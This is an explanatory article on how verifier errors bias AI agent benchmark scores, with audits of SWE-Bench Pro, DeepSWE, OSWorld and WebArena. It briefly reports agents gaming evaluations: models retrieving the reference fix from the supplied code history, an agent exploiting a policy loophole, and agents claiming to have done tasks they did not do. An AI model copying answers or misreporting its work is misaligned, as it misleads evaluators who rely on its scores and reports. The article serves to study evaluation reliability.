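# How Verifier Errors Bias Scores in AI Agent Benchmarks, and When the Bias Can Be Bounded

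## What does a verifier do, and in which two ways can it be wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps. It uses tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database, and chooses each step based on what the last one did. An agent benchmark measures how often agents succeed at such work. It consists of a set of tasks, each with an instruction and an environment to act in, together with a procedure that marks every attempt as passed or failed. The score is the share of attempts that pass. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, benchmark results also inform that company's decisions on safety and deployment.

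A verifier marks each run, meaning one attempt by an agent at one task, as a pass or a fail. (Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" for verifier and "trial" for run.) The verifier may be a test suite, a script that inspects files, a second language model or a person. It can fail a run that completed the task or pass one that did not. Either error can make the reported score differ from the agent's true success rate.

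### Why agents are hard to grade

Marking a multiple-choice exam takes one comparison per question. An agent might instead produce an edited codebase, a spreadsheet with matching slides, or an email in someone's inbox. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) attributes the difficulty of grading agents to these unstructured outcomes and to the elaborate setup of tools and environments that agent tasks need.

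Verifying an agent's work is difficult largely because a task can have many acceptable solutions. Two engineers can repair the same bug with different code. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent called particular tools in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. A verifier also cannot rely on the agent's own account, since an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. An agent may also break a rule on the way to a correct final state, and a check of that state alone can miss the violation. Live environments change too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists changing websites, expired credentials and virtual machines that lack the hardware a task requires.

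### The main kinds of verifier

Programming benchmarks mostly rely on unit tests that the agent cannot see. These small programs run the agent's code and check its behaviour. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, the agent receives a real bug report or feature request and the code as it stood before the human fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two groups of tests that determine whether the agent's solution passes: tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The tests are written with one particular solution in mind, so they can reject other correct solutions. In a case from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix without a function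 of that name fails on import.

Final-state checks suit agents that operate software. When the agent stops, a script compares files, settings, database records or the page on screen with what the task should have produced. Zhu and colleagues ask that the script accept every state a successful run could reach, since a script that accepts only one will reject good work that ends in another. They also ask that it check parts of the environment the task gave no reason to touch, since otherwise it will pass an agent that made the right change but also deleted something else.

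Answer matching compares the agent's reply with a reference answer, either whole or by searching for the reference inside the reply. Strict matching can reject correct answers, as on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, where Anthropic found the verifier penalising "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Loose matching can accept wrong answers, because a reply that lists every candidate answer, or puts "not" in front of the right one, still contains the reference string.

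When no script can check an agent's work, designers write a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language, and have a language model judge whether each criterion is met. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied model judges on tasks that junior investment bankers normally do. Each task in their sample had between 67 and 128 criteria.

All of these methods are usually checked against human review, but people disagree too. In the study by Dücker and colleagues, two bankers judged each criterion and gave the same verdict 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. Dong and colleagues had two groups of people judge 104 runs, deliberately including every run on which two model judges had disagreed, and the groups agreed on 85.6%. A verifier's measured error rate therefore reflects noise in the human judgments as well as the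 verifier's own errors.

Most of the evidence on verifier errors concerns a handful of benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, which engineers screened for fairness, and hidden unit tests.
- SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 longer programming problems from 41 codebases, 731 of them public, and again hidden unit tests, as Deng, Da and colleagues explain in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025).
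- Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line jobs, such as compiling code or configuring a system, each with a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).
- τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench simulate customer service, for an airline or a shop, with a second model in the role of the customer; the verifier checks final records and sometimes the agent's replies.
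- WebArena sets tasks in a web browser and checks answers, addresses, page contents and the records behind the site.
- OSWorld sets tasks on a whole desktop computer and inspects the state in which the agent leaves it.

### The two errors in one table

Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks and one agent attempts each task five times, for 100 runs in all. Of these runs, 60 actually meet the stated requirement and 40 do not. The verifier, which can make mistakes, passes 52.

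| | Verifier passes the run | Verifier fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run meets the requirement | 48 | 12 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Run does not meet it | 4 (false acceptances) | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

A false rejection, which many papers call a false negative, occurs when the verifier fails a run that meets the requirement. A false acceptance, or false positive, occurs when the verifier passes a run that does not meet it. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct runs that the verifier rejects, here 12 of 60, or 20%. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong runs that it accepts, here 4 of 40, or 10%. The true success rate, θ, is 60%, but the measured score, *m*, is 52%, because the verifier passed only 48 of the correct runs and also passed 4 wrong ones.

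An output that meets the stated requirement is compliant, whatever verdict it receives, but people can disagree about what the requirement was. They have to settle that before they can fill in the table. For example, Anthropic reports that one of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, handled a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the evaluation as written, yet Anthropic considers the result better for the customer. The verdict was a false rejection if the task was to serve the customer within the letter of the policy, but it was correct if the task was to apply the policy as its designers intended.

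### Four denominators

The hypothetical verifier's error rate can be correctly stated in at least four ways, all of which appear in published work. To compute the last one, we also assume that the twelve false rejections fall on six tasks and the four false acceptances on three other tasks.

| Share of | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right runs, or truly wrong runs | 12 of 60 = 20% | 4 of 40 = 10% |
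| Recorded failures, or recorded passes | 12 of 48 = 25% | 4 of 52 = 7.7% |
| All runs | 12 of 100 = 12% | 4 of 100 = 4% |
| Tasks | 6 of 20 = 30% | 3 of 20 = 15% |

The top row holds *r* and *a*, which describe the verifier and are necessary for any calculation of bias. They are also the hardest to measure, because an auditor must know whether the verifier was right both when it passed an attempt and when it failed one.

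Audits often examine only recorded failures. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 failed runs, so their 10.7% for false rejections is a share of recorded failures. This share depends on the agent as well as the verifier. If *r* stays at 20% and *a* at 10%, but a stronger agent gets 90 of 100 runs right, the verifier rejects 18 correct runs and 9 wrong ones. False rejections then make up two thirds of the recorded failures, up from a quarter for the weaker agent.

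When both errors are counted as shares of all runs, they can be added, so the invented verifier gives a wrong verdict on 16% of runs. However, 45% of its tasks had at least one wrong verdict. Task-level figures tend to look alarming because a single wrong verdict is enough to count a task, and they often come from a selected group of tasks. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, but it audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. If the other 362 were all sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed.

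The choice of denominator can change which error seems more common. Dücker and colleagues publish full counts for their verifier, Gandalf, over 2,464 rubric criteria (the unit here is a criterion, not a run as in the invented example). Gandalf averaged 111.3 false rejections and 114.7 false acceptances per pass through the data. It wrongly rejected 6.8% of the criteria that were truly met and wrongly accepted 13.8% of those that were not, so false acceptance looks twice as common as false rejection. But 13.4% of its "unmet" verdicts were false rejections and only 7.0% of its "met" verdicts were false acceptances, so by that measure false acceptance looks half as common. As shares of all criteria, the two errors are nearly equal and total 9.2%.

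News coverage can blur these definitions. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that, in an audit of SWE-Bench Pro by the startup Datacurve, the benchmark's tests passed 8.5% of the faulty solutions and failed 24% of the sound ones, with an overall error rate of 32%. But if 8.5% of wrong runs and 24% of correct runs got the wrong verdict, the overall rate would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%. The numbers do fit if both are shares of all the runs in the audit, since they then add up to 32.5%. On that reading, *r* and *a* are both higher than the corresponding figures in the article.

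### When the labels swap

The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on which outcome counts as positive. Deng and colleagues describe a common false negative in unit tests, the false rejection of a valid solution whose interface differs from the one the tests require. Dücker and colleagues take "unmet" as the positive class, so they count a false rejection as a false positive and a false acceptance as a false negative.

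About two thirds of the paper's criteria are met, so a verifier that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding a single fault. Measuring how well the verifier detects unmet criteria exposes this failure, which is why the paper treats "unmet" as the positive class. Under that convention, a false positive is a false rejection, so anyone who records the paper's false positives as false acceptances gets the direction of the bias backwards.

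### Broken tasks and missing verdicts

Some faults in a benchmark are in the task rather than the verifier. Zhu and colleagues therefore separate outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity holds when the verifier passes a run if and only if the agent succeeded at the task, so false rejections and false acceptances both violate it. Task validity holds when an agent can succeed at the task if and only if the agent has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

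Their example of poor task validity is τ-bench, which includes requests that the agent ought to turn down, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing at all leaves the records as they should be, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks. The records are right, but the agent has shown no grasp of ticketing rules. (If the requirement includes explaining the refusal to the customer, these runs are false acceptances too. The boundary moves with the requirement, as it did for the flight loophole.)

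Tasks can also be impossible. Dong and colleagues found an OSWorld task about the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Every run fails, and those verdicts are accurate because no run met the requirement, but they provide no information about the agent. Dong and colleagues count such cases separately from false rejections, then include both in a total of 15.3% "wrong" failure verdicts.

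Misdescribed tasks are harder to classify. Anthropic reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, found tasks in which agents were instructed to reach a certain score, but the verifier required them to exceed it. A workable rule is to judge agents by the stated requirement. Failing an agent that reached the stated score is then a false rejection, whether the mistake was in the description or the verifier. If the stated requirement is impossible to meet, or the description leads agents towards the wrong behaviour altogether, the task is broken.

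OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, but it uses the word more broadly, to cover tests that are too strict, prompts that omit what the tests require, tests that check too little, and misleading prompts. The direction of the bias can't be determined from the 30% figure alone, because overly strict tests lower scores while tests that check too little raise them.

Finally, a run can end with no verdict. The environment may crash, or a judging model may return text that software cannot read. Gandalf leaves the verdict blank and tries those criteria again. Leaving such runs out or counting them as failures can change the score even when the verifier makes no errors. If ten further runs in the invented benchmark had crashed before grading, leaving them out would keep the score at 52%, while counting them as failures would lower it to 52 of 110, or 47%.

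Whole tasks can drop out in the same way. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI reports scores on 484 of the 500 problems. Leaving out the rest made little difference in the case it checked, where GPT-5 Mini's two scores were 59.8% and 59.9%. When an agent exhausts its token budget, however, Epoch AI makes it submit its work as it stands, so the verifier still has something to judge.

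## How far does each error move one agent's score?

Once every run has a verdict, the recorded passes consist of the correct runs that the verifier let through and the wrong runs that it let through as well. Correct runs are a share θ of the total, and the verifier passes 1 − *r* of them. Wrong runs are the remaining 1 − θ, and the verifier passes *a* of those. The measured score is the sum:

*m* = θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)*a*

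On the invented benchmark, with θ at 60%, *r* at 20% and *a* at 10%, this comes to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, the 52% that the verifier reported. Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias:

*m* − θ = (1 − θ)*a* − θ*r*

In the example, false acceptances add 4 points and false rejections take away 12, so the score ends up 8 points too low.

The size of each effect depends on the agent as well as the verifier. A verifier can wrongly accept only wrong runs, so false acceptances do most when the agent mostly fails. An agent that never succeeds still scores *a*, all of it error. An agent that always succeeds leaves no wrong runs to accept, and it scores 1 − *r*. The same verifier therefore overstates weak agents and understates strong ones. The changeover comes where the two effects cancel:

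θ* = *a*/(*a* + *r*)

For the invented verifier, the crossing point, where the raw score equals true accuracy, is one third. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same crossing point for model judges and gives the example of a lenient judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its crossing point is 75%, so the raw score overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below that.

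Knowing that a verifier is "strict" or "lenient" is therefore not enough to tell whether a given score is too high or too low. The invented verifier sounds strict because it rejects correct runs at twice the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, but it still overstates the score of any agent whose true success rate is below one third.

The formula can also be arranged around the crossing point:

*m* − θ* = *J*(θ − θ*), where *J* = 1 − *a* − *r*

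Verifier errors pull every score towards θ*, and *J* is the fraction of the true distance that remains. With *J* at 0.7, an agent whose true score is 26.7 points above θ* gets a measured score only 18.7 points above it. If *a* and *r* add up to more than 1, *J* is negative and the score falls as the agent improves. This can happen on single tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, describes a task from the flipt codebase, where the original developers had made the "is not one of" operator behave exactly like "is one of". They fixed this later, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

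The formula holds exactly for any set of runs, provided *r* and *a* are the error rates on those same runs. Applying rates measured on one group of agents or tasks to another assumes that the rates are the same for both.

### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Datacurve published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026, alongside its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten configurations of frontier models on every task three times, for 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. By the model's judgment, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

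Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 8.5% of failures (*a* = 0.085) and wrongly rejects 24% of successes (*r* = 0.24). The crossing point, where the score equals the true success rate, is then 0.085/0.325, or about 26%. An agent with a true success rate of 10% scores about 15%, roughly 1.5 times its true rate. An agent with a true rate of 80% scores 62.5%, and a perfect agent scores 76%.

However, the article's overall error rate of 32% makes sense only if both figures are shares of all runs. Datacurve's own summary gives slightly different numbers, 8% false positives and 25% false negatives, with no denominator for either.

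If the 8.5% and 24% are shares of all runs, the verifier's errors added 8.5 points to the combined score of the audited runs and removed 24, leaving it 15.5 points too low. Predicting another agent's score takes more work, because *a* and *r* then depend on how many of the audited runs were correct. For example, if the combined score was 50%, then 65.5% of the audited runs were correct, and the verifier rejected 24 of every 65.5 correct runs and accepted 8.5 of every 34.5 wrong ones. The table shows the result for three assumed scores.

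| Reading of 8.5% and 24% | *a* | *r* | Crossing point | True 10% reads as | True 80% reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are *a* and *r* | 8.5% | 24% | 26% | 15.3% | 62.5% |
| Shares of all runs; audited runs scored 40% | 19% | 43% | 31% | 22.9% | 49.2% |
| Shares of all runs; audited runs scored 50% | 25% | 37% | 40% | 28.5% | 55.6% |
| Shares of all runs; audited runs scored 60% | 35% | 32% | 52% | 38.0% | 61.5% |

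The choice of reading matters most for the weak agent, whose true 10% success rate could be measured as anything from 15% to 38%. *J* drops from 0.68 to between 0.34 and 0.39, which would make SWE-Bench Pro much worse at distinguishing agents than the headline rates suggest.

Applying any of these rows to the whole benchmark conflicts with a reported score. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the 731 public tasks in eight months. With *r* at 24%, no agent could score above 76%, and with the values in the other rows, the ceiling would be between 57% and 68%. The agent that scored 80.3% must have faced a false rejection rate below 20%.

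The sample may be part of the explanation. Overly narrow tests tend to reject correct solutions to the same task repeatedly, so the audit is closer to 30 observations than to 900. If 24% of the runs were false rejections, they would equal all the runs from about seven tasks, and a different sample of 30 tasks could easily have included fewer bad ones. Agents may also differ in how often narrow tests reject their correct solutions. A model that has seen the original fix will tend to choose the function names that the tests import. Datacurve found that the code history supplied with SWE-Bench Pro tasks contained the fix, and that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved it in more than 12% of their audited runs. A copied fix passes even the narrowest test, as long as the test works.

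### How far to trust the judge

Datacurve's figures also depend on the judging model being right. According to the published notes to a talk by Datacurve engineer Shi (*DeepSWE*, 2026), a later technical report describes the audit result as disagreement between the verifier and the judge, which is different from an error rate measured against the truth.

The error rates an audit measures could differ greatly from the verifier's true ones. Suppose the verifier is perfect, but the judge used to audit it wrongly accepts 30% of bad patches and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If half the runs are correct, the audit will show false rejections by the verifier on 15% of all runs and false acceptances on 5%, even though the judge made all of these errors. Datacurve found the same pattern of more false rejections than false acceptances.

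*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested model judges on patches that 35 agent submissions produced for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. Three judges rejected a median of between 9.6% and 22.2% of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Judges could accept most successful patches and still accept many unsuccessful ones. However, the study treated the test results as correct, and the tests reject some correct patches, so some of the apparent leniency may come from judges rightly accepting those patches.

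The better evidence in Datacurve's favour is that judge and verifier hardly ever disagreed on DeepSWE. Most of the models fail most of the tasks there, so a judge that accepted 30% of bad patches would have disagreed often with the verifiers. The judge could still be worse on SWE-Bench Pro, where it is often less clear what a task requires, but that seems more likely to explain some of the gap than all of it.

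Other audits also found both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, but in different proportions. The LessWrong post, which covers 100 randomly chosen tasks, lists tests that barely check the requested feature among the most common problems. OpenAI's human reviewers flagged insufficient test coverage more often than any other problem, on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Datacurve, by contrast, counted nearly three times as many false rejections as false acceptances. These findings are compatible because the other two audits counted tasks while Datacurve counted runs, and a lenient test affects a run's score only when the agent submits an incomplete solution that passes it.

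### DeepSWE's own error rates

For DeepSWE, Datacurve reports 0.3% false acceptances and 1.1% false rejections. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's 113 tasks as written from scratch, with hand-written verifiers that check the code's behavior rather than its implementation. The error rates are low enough that their denominator hardly matters. If they are *a* and *r*, no score is off by more than 1.1 points, and the 70% that GPT-5.5 achieved at launch corresponds to a true rate of 70.7%. If they are shares of all runs, the combined score is 0.8 points too low.

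But Datacurve built DeepSWE, chose the judge and has a commercial interest in the comparison. The rates are also based on very few errors, about three false acceptances and ten false rejections in 900 runs. An outside check has since found problems that the audit either missed or could not have detected.

Kim (2026) ran the simplest check in *Auditing DeepSWE*, putting each task's reference solution through that task's own verifier. Four of the 113 failed, and failed again when Kim reran them separately. Kim did not establish whether the tasks were broken, the tests gave inconsistent results, or the software they depend on had changed since release. If those four verifiers reject every correct solution, they lower a perfect agent's score by 3.5 points, about three times what a 1.1% error rate would allow. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four 29% of the time. Kim's check could not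 have caught false acceptances, because it used only solutions that ought to pass.

Two weeks later, Datacurve released *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which fixed the changed dependencies, removed inconsistent tests and moved grading into a separate environment. Datacurve ran ten configurations under both versions. Most scores moved by a few points, but the changes ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 9.1 (Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 28% to 37%). These changes can't all be attributed to the verifiers, because the agents' working environment also changed and the margins of error on individual scores are as large as 6 points. Still, a false rejection rate of 1.1% can't explain a 9-point gain by itself.

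### Verifiers that make only one kind of error

If a verifier never accepts a wrong run, *a* is zero and the formula shrinks to *m* = θ(1 − *r*). Solving for the true rate:

θ = *m*/(1 − *r*)

Since 1 − *r* is at most 1, θ is at least *m*, so the score is a lower bound on the true rate even when *r* is unknown. Knowing *r* gives the exact true rate. For example, a score of 52% with *r* at 20% means a true rate of 65%. At the same *r*, the shortfall grows with the score: a score of 10% means a true rate of 12.5%, while a score of 72% means a true rate of 90%.

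If instead the verifier never rejects a correct run, *r* is zero, and *m* = θ + (1 − θ)*a*. Then:

θ = (*m* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

Now θ is at most *m*, so the score is an upper bound on the true rate. If *a* is 10%, a score of 52% means a true rate of 46.7%. The inflation is largest for low scores. At the same *a*, a score of 12% means a true rate of 2.2%, so more than four fifths of the apparent successes are false, whereas a score of 91% means a true rate of 90%.

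Epidemiologists have long used the case where the measured rate is a lower bound. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) assumes that a positive PCR test for COVID-19 is always right but that the test misses some infections. If the test detects between 70% and 95% of infections, and 10% of tests come back positive, then between 10.5% and 14.3% of the people tested are infected. The same calculation bounds an agent's true success rate when the verifier never accepts a failure but rejects some successes.

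Very few agent verifiers plausibly err in only one direction. SWE-Bench Pro's tests both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones, and Datacurve's own audit found a few errors of each kind in DeepSWE's tests.

### When only limits on the error rates are available

Suppose an auditor doesn't know either error rate exactly but can justify an upper limit on each. If the verifier accepts at most a share *A* of wrong runs and rejects at most a share *R* of correct ones, those limits are enough to place the true success rate in an interval.

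For the upper end, look at the recorded passes. They include every correct run that the verifier let through, so θ(1 − *r*) can't be more than *m*. Dividing gives θ ≤ *m*/(1 − *r*), and the right-hand side is largest when *r* reaches its cap. For the lower end, look at the recorded failures. They include every wrong run that the verifier caught, so (1 − θ)(1 − *a*) can't be more than 1 − *m*. This limits the share of wrong runs to (1 − *m*)/(1 − *A*), and rearranging gives the other end:

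(*m* − *A*)/(1 − *A*) ≤ θ ≤ *m*/(1 − *R*)

The two earlier one-sided formulas give the ends of the interval. The true rate is at the top if the verifier makes no false acceptances and as many false rejections as the cap allows, and at the bottom in the opposite case. Both cases fit the data, so narrowing the interval requires more information.

If an agent scores 60%, with *A* at 10% and *R* at 20%, its true success rate lies between 0.5/0.9 = 55.6% and 0.6/0.8 = 75%. Setting both errors to their caps and solving for θ gives 71.4%, which is one possible value inside the interval, not either end of it.

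| Measured score | Lowest possible true rate | Highest possible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 55.6% | 75% |
| 80% | 77.8% | 100% |

(All rows use *A* = 10% and *R* = 20%.)

The interval extends *mR*/(1 − *R*) above the score and (1 − *m*)*A*/(1 − *A*) below it, or 15 points up and 4.4 points down in the 60% example. An auditor with limited time should therefore focus on tightening *R* when the score is high and *A* when it is low.

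The formula applies only when *m* lies between *A* and 1 − *R*. If the score is below *A*, every recorded pass could be a false acceptance, and the lower end is 0%. If it is above 1 − *R*, every recorded failure could be a false rejection, and the upper end is 100%. For example, if 24% is treated as a cap on false rejections, 1 − *R* is 76%, so the upper end for the 80.3% score on SWE-Bench Pro is 100%.

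Statisticians developed these methods long before AI agent benchmarks existed. Lee and colleagues trace the exact correction for known error rates to Rogan and Gladen in 1978, and *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) credits a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck. Reporting an interval when the data and some weak assumptions can't determine a single value is called partial identification. Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski gave it a standard treatment for faulty data in 1995, starting from a cap on the share of records that might be wrong. In its simplest form, their result means that if at most 16% of a benchmark's verdicts are wrong, the true success rate is within 16 percentage points of the score. Separate caps on *a* and *r* usually give a narrower interval, because they account for the number of runs on which each error could occur.

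*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* addresses the medical version of the problem with Datacurve's judge. If researchers estimate a test's error rates by comparing it with another imperfect test, they may know those rates only within a range, so the infection rate they calculate is also a range. Datacurve's 8.5% and 24% also come from comparison with an imperfect reference, so caps on the error rates should be set somewhat above these estimates.

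Each cap must also apply to the right denominator. Stoye illustrates the problem with an earlier analysis of COVID-19 data by Manski and Francesca Molinari, who assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. If 10% of tests are positive, that assumption alone places the infection rate among those tested between 19% and 46%. It also implies that the test detects only 22% to 53% of infections, which Stoye considers far too low to be plausible. Similarly, if an agent scores 10% and an auditor estimates that between 10% and 40% of its recorded failures were really successes, even the low end of that estimate raises the agent's success rate to 19% and implies that the verifier rejects 47% of correct runs.

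## How many recorded failures are really successes?

The most direct way to look for false rejections is to rejudge runs that a benchmark recorded as failures. This gives *f*, the share of recorded failures that were really successes. Recorded failures make up 1 − *m* of all runs, so correcting the mistaken ones adds *f*(1 − *m*) to the score.

### Failed runs on web and desktop tasks

Dong and colleagues drew their 150 failed runs from the public records of five benchmarks, sampling across several agents. In 16 of the runs (10.7%, 95% confidence interval 6.7% to 16.6%), the agent had in fact completed the task. Seven more runs (4.7%, interval 2.3% to 9.3%) failed because the task was broken, and in another five the evidence was inconclusive.

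| Benchmark | What the verifier checks | Failed runs audited | False rejections | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 |
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page state | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, for tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
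| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 (21.7%) |

Each benchmark's sample is small, so the same method gives wide intervals. WebArena's interval is 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's result of zero is consistent with a true share as high as 14%. The overall figure of 10.7% also depends on the mix of benchmarks, and more than a third of the runs came from OSWorld.

An agent that scores 60% has recorded failures on the other 40% of its runs. If 10.7% of those failures were really successes, correcting them raises the score by 4.3 points, to 64.3%. Across the confidence interval, the gain ranges from 2.7 to 6.6 points. For an agent that scores 20%, the same share would add 8.6 points. However, a single verifier is unlikely to produce the same share for both agents, because it would have to reject 6.7% of the stronger agent's correct runs and 30% of the weaker agent's.

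The 64.3% is not an estimate of the true success rate either, because the audit sampled only recorded failures and so could not find false acceptances. Dong and colleagues make no claim about how common those are. If one in fourteen of the agent's recorded passes were false, the two kinds of error would cancel and the true success rate would be 60%.

The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for disagreement about what counts as success. Two model judges labelled all 150 runs. People also labelled 104 of them, and the labels for the other 46 rest on the two models' agreement. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude Sonnet labelled 7.7% of the failure verdicts wrong and one of the human groups labelled 20.2% wrong, counting both false rejections and broken tasks. Both models found fewer false rejections without screenshots (8 instead of 14 for one, 6 instead of 10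 for the other), so an audit based on text logs alone would probably miss many of them.

A later audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026), gives a firmer number for a smaller version of WebArena. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks under four conditions, and people then reviewed the failures. The agent always had a memory aid that recorded its progress, but the conditions differed in how many steps it could take and whether it also received a written guide to the procedure.

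| Condition | Recorded passes | Recorded failures | Failures overturned | Share of failures | Share of all successes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 116 | 9 | 7.8% | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, with guide | 49 | 116 | 12 | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 122 | 14 | 11.5% | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, with guide | 51 | 114 | 12 | 10.5% | 19.0% |

In total, reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10%, which is close to Dong and colleagues' overall figure. The corrections raised each score by between 5.5 and 8.5 points. The last column is more useful for calculating bias. It equals the false rejection rate *r* if every recorded pass was a true success, and understates *r* if some were false acceptances, because there were then fewer true successes. So if the reviewers were right, the verifier rejected at least a fifth of GPT-5.5's correct runs overall.

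The reviewers changed a verdict only when the state of the website, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had done what the task asked. A claim in the agent's own notes was not enough. In one run the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran the report, so the reviewers left the run marked as a failure. The same 165 tasks appear in all four conditions, so the 47 corrections may come from far fewer than 47 tasks, and a different set of tasks could give quite a different rate.

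### Why correct work fails a scripted check

Dong and colleagues found five false rejections in WebArena, all caused by answer matching. In one, the agent correctly identified which five of the top ten posts in a book forum recommended a single book, but the verifier failed it. Reviewers in Gan and colleagues' study accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra words, and items in any order when the task didn't specify one. A literal text comparison can reject all of these.

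Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper presenting a computer-use agent, lists corrections to WebArena, including one for a task whose reference answer was 24 orders when the right number was 21. The verifier for that task fails every agent that counts correctly and passes any that repeats the benchmark designers' mistake. The paper also counts 45 WebArena tasks that require an exact match and 176 that require the reply to include a given phrase. The agent's developers replaced both kinds of check for their own evaluation.

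On OSWorld, all eight false rejections came from final-state checks that missed alternative valid solutions. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has longer tasks, which leave more room for such variation. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, describes a task in which the agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that schedules it by a slightly different route, or with a small difference in formatting or timing, gets zero, the same score as an agent that never tried.

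Shi and colleagues' other example from OSWorld 2.0 is less convincing as a case of false rejection. The agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files, and the verifier makes a single comparison with a reference file. A leading model scored 0 on this task while two weaker models scored 1. Shi and colleagues treat this as a ranking inversion caused by all-or-nothing grading. But a strong model can make a mistake on one task, and if the task was to produce a complete checklist, an incomplete one should fail.

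A run can also go wrong in its last step. In the study by Gan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It had an answer of about three hours and 24 minutes by the fourth step, but then issued badly formatted commands to end the run. Whether the failure verdict was a false rejection depends on whether the task included issuing a valid final command. A company that wants to use the agent might well count that command as part of the task.

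WorkArena's verifiers compare specific fields in business records. These fields usually have few acceptable values, which may be why Dong and colleagues found no false rejections there.

*WebArena Verified* attempts to repair WebArena along similar lines. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, corrected faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. They replaced phrase matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, so that two ways of writing the same date, for instance, can count as equal. For tasks that change something on the site, the verifier now inspects the site's underlying records. The agent also has to reply in a fixed format, with separate fields for its status and the data it retrieved. According to ServiceNow's documentation for the benchmark, this reduces false rejections caused by parsing.

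The developers report that false rejections fell by about 11% on the one baseline agent they evaluated. This could be a relative reduction, which would leave most of the false rejections in place, or 11 percentage points of all runs, which would be more than Gan and colleagues recovered in any of their four conditions. Gan and colleagues also cite earlier work that found rule-based checkers can underreport success on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs. Dong and colleagues drew their 93 web runs from the same collection, so their result is not fully independent of the earlier one.

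### Unit tests that reject working code

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a second review of 138 of these, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

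In 49 of those problems the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of one particular implementation, as in the `get_annotation` case. In another 26 the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. For example, a single change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate faults. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often implemented the described fix correctly and then failed on the other two. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

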